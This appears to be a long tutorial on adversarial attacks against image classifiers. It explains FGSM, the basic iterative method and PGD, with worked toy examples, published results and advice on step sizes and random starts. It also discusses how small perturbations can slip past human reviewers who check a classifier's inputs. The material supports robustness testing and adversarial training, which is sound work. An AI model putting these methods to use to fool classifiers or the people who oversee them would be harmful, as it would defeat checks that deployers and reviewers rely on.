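# One-step and iterative adversarial attacks, and why the smallest perturbation matters when people check a classifier

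## What is being tested, and what the human check adds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, while a person would still give it the original one. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. In a photograph, it can be so faint that the two versions look identical side by side. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists adversarial examples in audio, video, text and malware, but images are the simplest case because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each one.

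An adversarial attack is a procedure for computing such a perturbation. People who deploy classifiers run attacks against their own systems to learn how easily the labels change. Many of these systems also have a human reviewer, such as a radiologist who looks at the same scan, a security analyst who gets the doubtful cases, or a guard beside a face scanner. The reviewer changes what counts as a successful attack, and therefore what a test should measure.

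### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel has one brightness value from 0 to 255 in a greyscale image, or three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. One step on the brightness scale is called a level. Research papers usually rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, which makes one level 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the format discards differences smaller than one level.

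A neural-network classifier is a function that turns that list into a list of scores, one for each possible label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the standard form, in which a last step called softmax turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest number. The network's weights (its internal parameters) stay fixed after training, and an attack changes only the input.

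To do that well, the attacker needs to know which pixel changes raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. During training, a program uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Backpropagation can also calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value. The resulting list, with one entry per pixel value, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A positive entry means that slightly brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a larger entry means that the loss rises faster.

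Take a toy image of two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and a classifier that outputs "cat" when

f = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 15

is positive and "dog" when it is negative. An image with brightnesses 120 and 80 has f = 25, so it is a cat. The loss for "cat" rises as f falls, so the gradient points along (−3, +4): darken the first pixel, brighten the second. The images for which f is exactly zero form a line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label switches. Changing our image by (−3, +4) levels takes it to (117, 84), which lies on the boundary, and the slightest further push makes it a dog.

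The shortest route to a straight boundary runs perpendicular to it, and its length here is 25 divided by the length of the arrow (3, −4), which is 5 levels. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a given input as this shortest distance to a change of label. For a real network, the boundary curves through a space with thousands of dimensions, and no formula gives the distance. The gradient is reliable only near the point where it was computed, which explains much of the difference between one-step and iterative attacks.

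### The size of a perturbation

Papers throughout the literature use two measures of a perturbation's size. The L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the toy perturbation (−3, +4), the L∞ size is 4 levels and the L2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5 levels.

L∞ and L2 can rank perturbations differently. Darkening the first toy pixel and brightening the second by 3.6 levels each also reaches the boundary. That change is smaller by L∞ (3.6 against 4) but slightly larger by L2 (5.05 against 5). The difference can be much greater on a full-size image. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by one level gives an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of 388. Changing only one value, from 0 to 255, gives a size of 255 by both measures, so it is the smaller change by L2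 and the larger by L∞.

Neither number shows which of the two a person would notice first. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they do not say which is best. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give a counterexample in which a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would see the change, though the perturbation is large by every measure of this kind. A size in levels describes the perturbation, so a test that involves people has to measure separately what they notice.

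### The search for the nearest misclassified image

Fooling classifiers on purpose is older than current neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to use gradients to fool neural networks. One group, which included Biggio and Roli, was studying how to evade security software.

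The other group, around Christian Szegedy at Google, was trying to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected a meaningful change, such as a different background or a differently shaped object, but could barely see any difference.

Their method, in Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was a search for the nearest misclassified image. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r of least L2 size such that the network labels x + r as l, with every pixel value still in its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

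c · (size of r) + (loss of x + r, measured against the wrong label l)

A large c keeps the perturbation small but may not change the label, while a small c changes the label with more distortion than necessary. The researchers therefore tried a range of values of c, and for each one ran L-BFGS, an optimisation routine that takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each step. The fast gradient sign method, the standard single-step attack, came a year later.

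The search succeeded on every image tried, for every network studied. For AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. If this is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure used in the paper's other experiments, it comes to about 1.7 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper prints some of these altered images, all of which AlexNet classified as "ostrich".

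Their comparison with random noise is probably the more useful result for a tester. One small network for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after perturbations averaging 0.065, about 17 levels. Random noise of 0.3, more than four times as strong, produced errors on only 4.3% of the images. The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, and someone who tested this network with noise alone would have thought it quite robust.

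The ostrich attack was targeted, meaning it aimed at one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so its smallest perturbation can never be larger than the smallest one that reaches a particular wrong label.

### Two questions about the same input

A tester can set a budget, usually written ε, that limits perturbations to the same size for every input, and then check whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label. Alternatively, the tester can set no budget and look for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes each input's label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both as accepted definitions of robustness. The first is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs, and the second is the average or median distance to the nearest misclassified input. *AttackBench*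 (2024), a comparison of attack methods, calls the corresponding families of attacks "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm".

If testers know the smallest perturbation that changes a photograph's label, they also know whether an attack can succeed within any given budget. Suppose three photographs have smallest L∞ perturbations of 1, 3 and 9 levels. An attacker can change the label of one photograph with a budget of 2 levels, two with 4 levels, and all three with 10. A tester who ran only the 4-level test would learn that two photographs fail, but not that one of them, the one a reviewer is least likely to catch, fails at a quarter of that budget.

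However, nobody can be sure of having found the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the size an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum. If a 3-level perturbation changes the label, 2 levels might also have been enough. Fixed-budget tests have the same weakness, because an attack that fails may be a poor attack. Both errors make the classifier look more robust than it is.

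Biggio and Roli think the field is wrong to focus on minimal perturbations. They argue that an attacker who may change the input by a given amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary, and will use the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label. They consider minimal perturbations useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but think a security assessment should use high-confidence attacks at increasing budgets. That seems right when nobody looks at the input, but if a person checks it, the larger perturbation may make the attack easier to notice.

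### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer can *relabel the input* by deciding what it is and comparing that with the machine's answer. An adversarial example keeps its original label in a person's eyes, so a reviewer who works independently and judges correctly will disagree with the machine however small the perturbation is. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) illustrates this, although its attack rewrote the X-rays with an image generator instead of perturbing them by a few levels. A clinician's diagnostic reading of most images stayed the same, while the output of the automated systems changed substantially. A second reading of every image would have exposed most of those failures.

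But the classifier was supposed to save people from checking every image, so reviewers often relabel only a selection. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes an input to human analysts only when the model is uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs. A page that the model confidently mislabelled would never have reached an analyst, which is one reason to favour Biggio and Roli's confident attacks.

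A reviewer can also *notice that the input looks altered*, even without a label of their own to compare with the machine's. Gilmer and colleagues imagine guards at a restricted area where cameras look for banned people. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for anything suspicious. This kind of check depends on whether the perturbation is visible, so its size matters only as far as it affects that. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a photograph classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one level that a guard would not notice.

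The reviewer may instead see only the label. Someone who reads a list of results without the pictures can object to a label only if it is implausible, so the size of the perturbation doesn't matter, but the choice of target does. A reviewer would question "ostrich" in a list of X-ray findings, but not "no abnormality".

For a reviewer who looks at the input, then, an alteration gets through only if two things are true of the same input. The machine's label has to change, since otherwise there is no error to let through. And the reviewer has to find nothing odd, either in the picture or in the match between the picture and the label. (This assumes that a suspicious reviewer can do something about it. The framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes its effectiveness depend on whether the available interventions work, as well as on whether people can detect the errors.)

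The attacker's two goals, changing the label and getting the image past a human reviewer, conflict. A larger perturbation budget gives the attacker more ways to change the label, but using it generally makes the image look stranger. The attacker's best choice is often a perturbation just large enough to work, so the smallest perturbation matters more when people check the images. A test at one large budget counts as successes some images that a reviewer would have rejected, and it doesn't show whether a smaller perturbation would also have changed the label.

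The definition in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a network that reads CT scans, requires that a perturbation leave the human reading unchanged. A scan can meet that requirement and still look abnormal, for example if it is covered in odd speckle. Someone asked only for a diagnosis might ignore speckle that they would not ignore if asked about tampering.

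Gilmer and colleagues doubt that imperceptible perturbations matter much to real attackers. They looked for a product or service where the attacker needed a perturbation that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers accept this. The makers of the phishing pages that NIST describes also used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. In the cases Gilmer and colleagues considered, being harder to notice often helped the attacker but was never strictly required. Before running any tests, a tester who cares about small perturbations should therefore be able to name the person who will look at the input and say what that person is looking for.

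### Why the attacker gets full access

In the usual test, called white-box, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and so can compute the exact gradient. NIST studies such attacks mainly because they show how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of full knowledge both conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against a fully informed attacker implies robustness against a less informed one, but not the reverse.

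The phishing pages show that the result does not predict what a typical attacker will do. Full access also covers only the classifier. Nobody can compute a gradient through the human reviewer, so evidence about what people notice has to come from experiments with people.

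## Running a one-step attack

A one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss at an image once, moves the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss by a size fixed in advance, and stops. The standard version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It fits on one line:

altered image = original image + ε · sign(gradient)

Here ε is the budget, measured in the L∞ norm. The sign function turns positive entries of the gradient into +1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. With a budget of 4 levels, each pixel value goes up by 4, goes down by 4 or stays the same. The program then clips the values to the range from 0 to 255. If ε is a whole number of levels, the tester can save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image without rounding.

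### Why only the sign matters

The formula throws away the size of every gradient entry, which looks odd, since a large entry marks a pixel that matters more. The reason is the L∞ limit. Write x for the image, g for the gradient of the loss at x, and η for the perturbation. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the changes:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while every ηᵢ stays between −ε and +ε. Under this limit, moving one pixel uses up none of the allowance of any other, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ goes as far as it may in the direction of gᵢ, so ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), and the product is then ε|gᵢ|. A pixel with a tiny gradient contributes very little, but moving it costs nothing, so it moves too.

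The products add up to a rise in the loss of about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result and its counterparts for other measures of perturbation size. The sign rule is specific to L∞. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is parallel to the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

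For the two-pixel classifier f = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 15, FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount. Changing both pixels by one level lowers f by 3 + 4 = 7. The image (120, 80) starts at f = 25, so it is still classified as a cat with a budget of 3 levels (f = 4) but as a dog with a budget of 4 (f = −3).

When f is linear, the straight-line approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two labels that converts its score into a probability. The loss curves, but it always rises as the score moves toward the wrong side, so the perturbation within the budget that moves the score furthest in that direction also raises the loss the most. With ten labels this no longer holds in general, because each label has its own weights and one perturbation usually can't line up with all of them.

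### How one level per pixel adds up

Suppose a linear classifier takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values scaled from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the image's 150,528 values by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the score is positive or negative. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, raising a single value from 0 to 1 changes the score by only 0.001.

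FGSM with a budget of one level changes every value by 1/255, each in the direction that hurts. The changes all add up:

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

A one-level change shifts the score by 0.59, which is enough to flip the label of any image whose score is within 0.59 of zero. A four-level change shifts it by 2.36. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities as logistic regression does, a score of 2 means 88% confidence, so a four-level change would flip a fairly confident label.

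Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by one level. About half the changes raise the score, half lower it, and they nearly cancel. When independent changes add up, their variances add, so the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The ratio between the two results is √150,528, or about 388. To match the effect of well-chosen changes of one level each, random changes would have to be about 388 levels each, on a scale that has only 255. This is why a tester learns so little about attacks from noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the same factor applies to L2 sizes. A perturbation in a random direction typically has to be on the order of √n times as large as the smallest one that reaches the boundary. Their proof covers linear classifiers and those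 whose boundaries curve gently enough, and their estimates matched measurements on deep networks well. They also considered an attacker who can use only a random set of directions, 1% as many as there are pixel values. This attacker needs a perturbation only about 10 times as large as the smallest one, which might still be hard to see.

Larger images can be easier to attack because the shift in the score grows with the number of pixel values, n. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the shift grows in proportion to n if the average weight stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by noting that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, of typical size 1/√n, to keep the signal from growing from layer to layer. The shift therefore grows with √n. If the example's images doubled in width and height, they would have four times as many values and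 the weights would halve, so changing each value by one level would move the score by 1.18. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth for most standard architectures at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted after training, although strong penalties on the gradient weakened it and eventually removed it. The 1/√n rule gives a typical starting weight of about 0.0026 for 150,528 inputs, so the 0.001 in the example is not an exaggeration.

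### The linear explanation and the results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this kind of attack to work. Designers favour almost linear components, such as the ReLU, because they make networks easier to train. The ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. If a network responds to small changes almost as a linear classifier does, a perturbation calculated as if the network were linear should fool it. This is the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and FGSM was partly a test of it.

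They ran the attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten labels) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
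| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network is far from linear, because it is confident only near patterns it has stored. It still made mistakes on more than half the altered digits, but with almost no confidence in them, which fits the explanation. So does another of their experiments, in which they moved one digit along the FGSM direction and varied ε. The scores changed in nearly straight stretches, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. (The explanation is disputed: Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject it.)

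In the ε column, the MNIST value of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, which runs from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size because an MNIST pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty. But Tanay and Griffin note that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see. A reviewer would name the digit correctly, but would probably notice the tampering if asked to look for it. The CIFAR-10 value can't be converted to levels because preprocessing changed the images' scale.

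The best-known result is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, mislabelled after a perturbation with ε = 0.007. This ε equals one brightness level, the smallest change the image format can store, after GoogLeNet converts brightnesses to a different numerical range. On a scale from 0 to 1, where one level is 1/255, the same ε would be nearly two levels. Anyone comparing budgets across papers therefore has to check which scale each paper uses.

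The panda is a single example, so it gives no error rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports rates for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its standard network misclassified about 22% of unaltered images and about 63% to 69% of images altered by FGSM with budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Two levels thus caused most of the added errors, and making the perturbation up to sixteen times larger added very few. In a related one-step test, the network's accuracy was 27.2% at 8 levels and 29.5% at 16, so doubling the perturbation made the attack slightly less effective. This is probably because the attack computes its direction at the original image, and that direction is less reliable for causing errors further away.

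### More change than the label requires

Carlini and Wagner say FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. It moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, even when a smaller change would flip the label. On the toy image, a budget of 10 levels produces (110, 90) and f = −45, far past the boundary, although 3.6 levels would have reached it.

A tester can remove some of this excess by keeping the direction and trying smaller values of ε, since each trial only requires running the classifier, with no new gradient. This gives the smallest L∞ perturbation exactly for a linear classifier with two labels, but only an upper bound on its size for a network, because a smaller perturbation in another direction might also change the label.

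However small ε is, FGSM still changes pixels that barely affect the score. Suppose that in the 150,528-value example, 1,528 of the values, about 1%, have weights of size 0.05 and the rest have weights of size 0.0005. Changing every value by one level still moves the score by 0.59. Changing only the important 1% by two levels moves it by 0.60. This second perturbation is twice as large by L∞ but only a fifth as large by L2, at 78 levels against 388. FGSM will never find it, because under an L∞ limit, changing every pixel moves the score the most. If reviewers are more likely to notice faint speckle over the whole picture than slightly stronger changes in a few places, testing with FGSM will overstate how easily they would catch a better attacker.

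### Choosing the label and batching the images

FGSM as given above is untargeted. To aim at a chosen wrong label, the attacker measures the loss against that label and subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient, which makes the network more likely to predict it. Kurakin and colleagues often targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability. For the untargeted version, they advise measuring the loss against the label the network predicts, even when the tester knows the true one, because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.

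Programs usually attack many images at once, which can weaken the attack unnoticed. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four photograph classifiers with batches of 1 to 128 images. Common software averages the loss over the batch, which divides every image's gradient by the number of images. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, this division can turn a very small gradient into zero, and FGSM then leaves that pixel unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the division wouldn't affect FGSM, because it doesn't change the gradient's sign. The effect was greater for attacks limited by L2 size than for those limited by L∞. In the most extreme case, an iterative L2 attack on Inception v3, the success rate fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. Adding up the losses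 instead of averaging them removed the problem without extra computation.

### What a single gradient costs, and who still needs the saving

FGSM runs the classifier once on the image and backpropagates once. An attack with T steps needs T forward and backward passes (*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, 2025), which must run in sequence because each step starts from the perturbation the previous one produced. The difference rarely matters to someone testing a few thousand images.

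Speed matters a great deal in adversarial training, where a network learns from altered images that the program recomputes as the weights change. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require five million attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast attack because the earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues was too slow to run during training. Training a maxout network on FGSM images reduced its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, roughly as expected, because random changes to pixels tend to cancel out, as coin tosses do.

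In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) count one round of FGSM training as two rounds of ordinary training, whereas an attack with N steps makes training roughly N times slower. They revived the one-step approach by starting each attack from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, their network trained in about 12 minutes and kept 46% accuracy under a strong iterative attack. Training with a seven-step attack and the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and reached 51%.

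Newer one-step methods have closed most of that gap. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods and tested each with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best multi-step method reached 50.5% accuracy after about 7,000 seconds of training. A one-step method called LIET reached 50.0% in about 2,600 seconds, while plain FGSM training reached only 37.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET matched the multi-step method (19.9% against 19.8%) in less than half the time. The competitive methods all add something to FGSM, such as a better starting point or a penalty on inconsistent answers.

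Other recent work also stays with one-step attacks because they take less computation. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) say that the computation needed for multi-step training severely limits its use on large datasets and deep networks, and they try their one-step method on medical images as well as the usual benchmarks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, uses one-step attacks to make robust training practical, while trying to prevent the sudden collapses that such training can suffer. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents an alternative that takes about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps, and acknowledges that one-step methods take less.

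Large-scale training doesn't in itself require a one-step attack. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained an image-and-text model on about 5 billion altered samples with two attack steps each, then on smaller sets of larger images with three and four steps.

Outside training, FGSM is used mainly as a baseline and a first screening. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and simple benchmarks because it takes little compute and is easy to interpret. Redgrave and Crum call it weak by modern standards but still highly effective against networks not trained to resist attacks. In a fixed-budget test, one success within the budget is enough to show that the classifier can be fooled on that image, so a tester can run FGSM on every image and use slower attacks only where it fails. The slower attacks are still needed there because resisting FGSM is only weak evidence of robustness.

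Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses FGSM as the main gradient-based check in an audit of models that predict patients' diagnoses and deaths from tables of measurements. Eniolade chose it because it needs only about one forward and one backward pass. It is also simple enough that AI agents could write it from a description. Two of the three models tested as agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed the whole audit correctly in all 18 of their runs. But the audit's hardened clinical models had been trained on FGSM perturbations, so a good FGSM score mostly shows that they learned to resist the attack used in their training.

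## Repeating the step within the same budget

FGSM computes one gradient and then changes every pixel value by the whole budget. An iterative attack has the same budget but takes small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one, so it can change course when the original gradient no longer gives a good direction.

### The loop

The simplest version is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. For a budget of ε levels and a step of α levels, it runs as follows:

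1. Start with the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each pixel value by α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to line 2, or stop after a set number of steps.

Lines 2 to 4 fit into one formula:

new image = clip(current image + α · sign(gradient at the current image))

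The iterative attack is the same as FGSM when it takes a single step with α equal to ε. Clipping keeps the L∞ size of the perturbation within ε, however many steps the attack takes. Suppose ε is 4, α is 1, and a pixel value starts at 100. Once the value reaches 104, clipping keeps it there if the next step is upward, but a downward step takes it back to 103.

An attacker can aim the loop at a chosen label in the same way as FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues called their targeted version the iterative least-likely class method because it aims at the label the classifier considers least likely for the image. They used it because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

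Most tests now use projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It changes only line 1. The attack first adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and starts from there. "Projection" means moving to the nearest point that respects the budget. Under an L∞ limit this is the clipping in line 4. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion whenever its length exceeds ε. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" looks wrong, but climbing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

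Few testers need to write the loop themselves, because the widely available library *Torchattacks* (2020) includes a PGD function. It takes the budget, the step size, the number of steps and a setting that turns the random start on or off. A report of a PGD test should give all four, because researchers use the name loosely. For example, some papers use it for attacks that start from the original image instead of a random point near it.

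### A classifier that one step can never fool

The two-pixel classifier from earlier had a straight boundary, so one gradient told the attacker everything. Here is one with a curved boundary:

f = 1 − x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 4x₁x₂

The input starts at (0, 0), where f = 1, and the label changes when f falls below 0. The units are arbitrary, and x₁ and x₂ can be negative. As before, the loss rises as f falls.

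At (0, 0), raising x₁ lowers f at a rate of 1, and lowering x₂ lowers it at a rate of 0.2. FGSM therefore moves to (ε, −ε), where

f = 1 − 1.2ε + 4ε²

This reaches its lowest value, 0.91, at ε = 0.15 and then rises. The one-step attack fails at every budget, so searching for a better ε in the same direction doesn't help.

The culprit is the last term, −4x₁x₂. At the starting point it contributes nothing to the gradient. But once x₁ has passed 0.05, raising x₂ lowers f instead of raising it, and the original instruction to lower x₂ has become wrong. An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 corrects the mistake at its second step:

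| Steps taken | x₁ | x₂ | f | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | x₁ up, x₂ down |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.92 | both up |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | both up |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | both up |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | both up |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.04 | none, the label has changed |

This perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.5, but a smaller budget also works. With ε = 0.42, clipping holds x₁ at 0.42 on the fifth step, which leaves f at 0.14. The sixth step raises x₂ to 0.4, and f drops to −0.01.

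The smallest perturbation that brings f to zero is about 0.41. When one variable is fixed, f is a straight-line function of the other, so its lowest value within any square around the start is at a corner. As the square grows, the first corner to reach zero is (0.41, 0.41). The attack with a budget of 0.42 comes very close to this minimum only because someone chose that budget, since the loop doesn't minimize the perturbation.

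### How much the gradient changes in real networks

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between two pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an exact method for finding every such border along a straight line between two images. They applied it to lines from an original image to its FGSM version, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

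The FGSM line crossed many linear pieces. It would have stayed within one if the network were linear around each image, as the linear explanation of adversarial examples supposes. In a normally trained network, the FGSM direction also contained more pieces than a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36, so the network was typically less linear in the direction of the attack.

The count of pieces is weak evidence by itself, because a line can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope and still be almost straight. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the FGSM direction had no more pieces than the random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradients along the line with the gradient at the original image, and found an average difference of more than 250%. That number matters more to an attacker, since it means that the direction FGSM uses is badly out of date before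 the end of the line. (Every FGSM image in this comparison had changed its label, so an outdated direction can still be good enough.)

Mądry and colleagues also found that some of the perturbations from their iterative attack pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that the perturbations aligned less with that gradient as the budget grew.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

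An attack can fail because its step is too large. In the two-variable example, if the budget and the step are both 0.42, the first step goes to (0.42, −0.42). Both signs of the gradient have flipped there, so the second step returns to (0, 0), and the attack alternates between these two points forever. With steps of 0.2 it succeeds in four steps, and with steps of 0.01 it takes about fifty.

The number of steps times the step size must be at least ε for an attack that starts from the original image to be able to use the full budget. An attack with a random start may begin at the wrong edge of the allowed range and have to travel 2ε to reach the other.

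Published settings mostly respect this:

- Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level and set the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever was smaller. That gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16.
- Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.
- Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, test with ten steps of ε/5, which add up to exactly 2ε.
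- *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes steps of ε/4 as common practice. It attacks CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, with 10 steps for the convolutional versions and 100 for the transformer versions.

Recent papers can also get this arithmetic wrong. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists a PGD test with a budget of 0.1, or 25.5 levels, a random start and five steps of 2 levels. Those steps can move a pixel value by only 10 levels in total. Even if the gradient's sign never changed, only about a fifth of the values would start close enough to the edge of the budget in the harmful direction to reach it, and the average value would end about 9 levels in that direction instead of 25.5. Much of the perturbation is random noise, which does little damage, so the nominal budget makes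 the test look much harsher than it is.

Rivas and Frank's training attack has a similar mismatch, since its ten steps of 0.01 can cover only 0.1 of the nominal 0.3 budget. They point this out and don't present the attack as a full search of the larger budget. Their final tests use the longer steps.

Extra steps bring diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss during 20 runs of PGD on the same image and found that it levelled off after a small number of steps. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD images, kept 50.0% accuracy under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20. So seven steps were enough to train that network but too few for a final test of it. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy drops. Newer variants such as Auto-PGD (APGD) adjust the step size as they run, so the tester has one fewer setting to get wrong.

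### Random starts

An attack that only climbs the loss can end at a local peak, where every small move within the budget lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the budget. This happens with the two-variable classifier when the budget is 0.5 and the attack starts at (−0.3, −0.3). Lowering both variables lowers f, so the attack moves to the corner (−0.5, −0.5) and stays there, with f at 0.4 and the label unchanged. At the opposite corner, (0.5, 0.5), f is −0.4.

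With very small steps, every start with x₁ + x₂ below −0.2 ends in the trap, and these starts make up 32% of the allowed square. The original point happens to be outside this region, so here a single random start is worse than starting from the original point. The remedy is to run the attack from several random starts and keep the best result. Five independent random starts would all fail only about 0.3% of the time.

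Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would reach a much higher loss than PGD.

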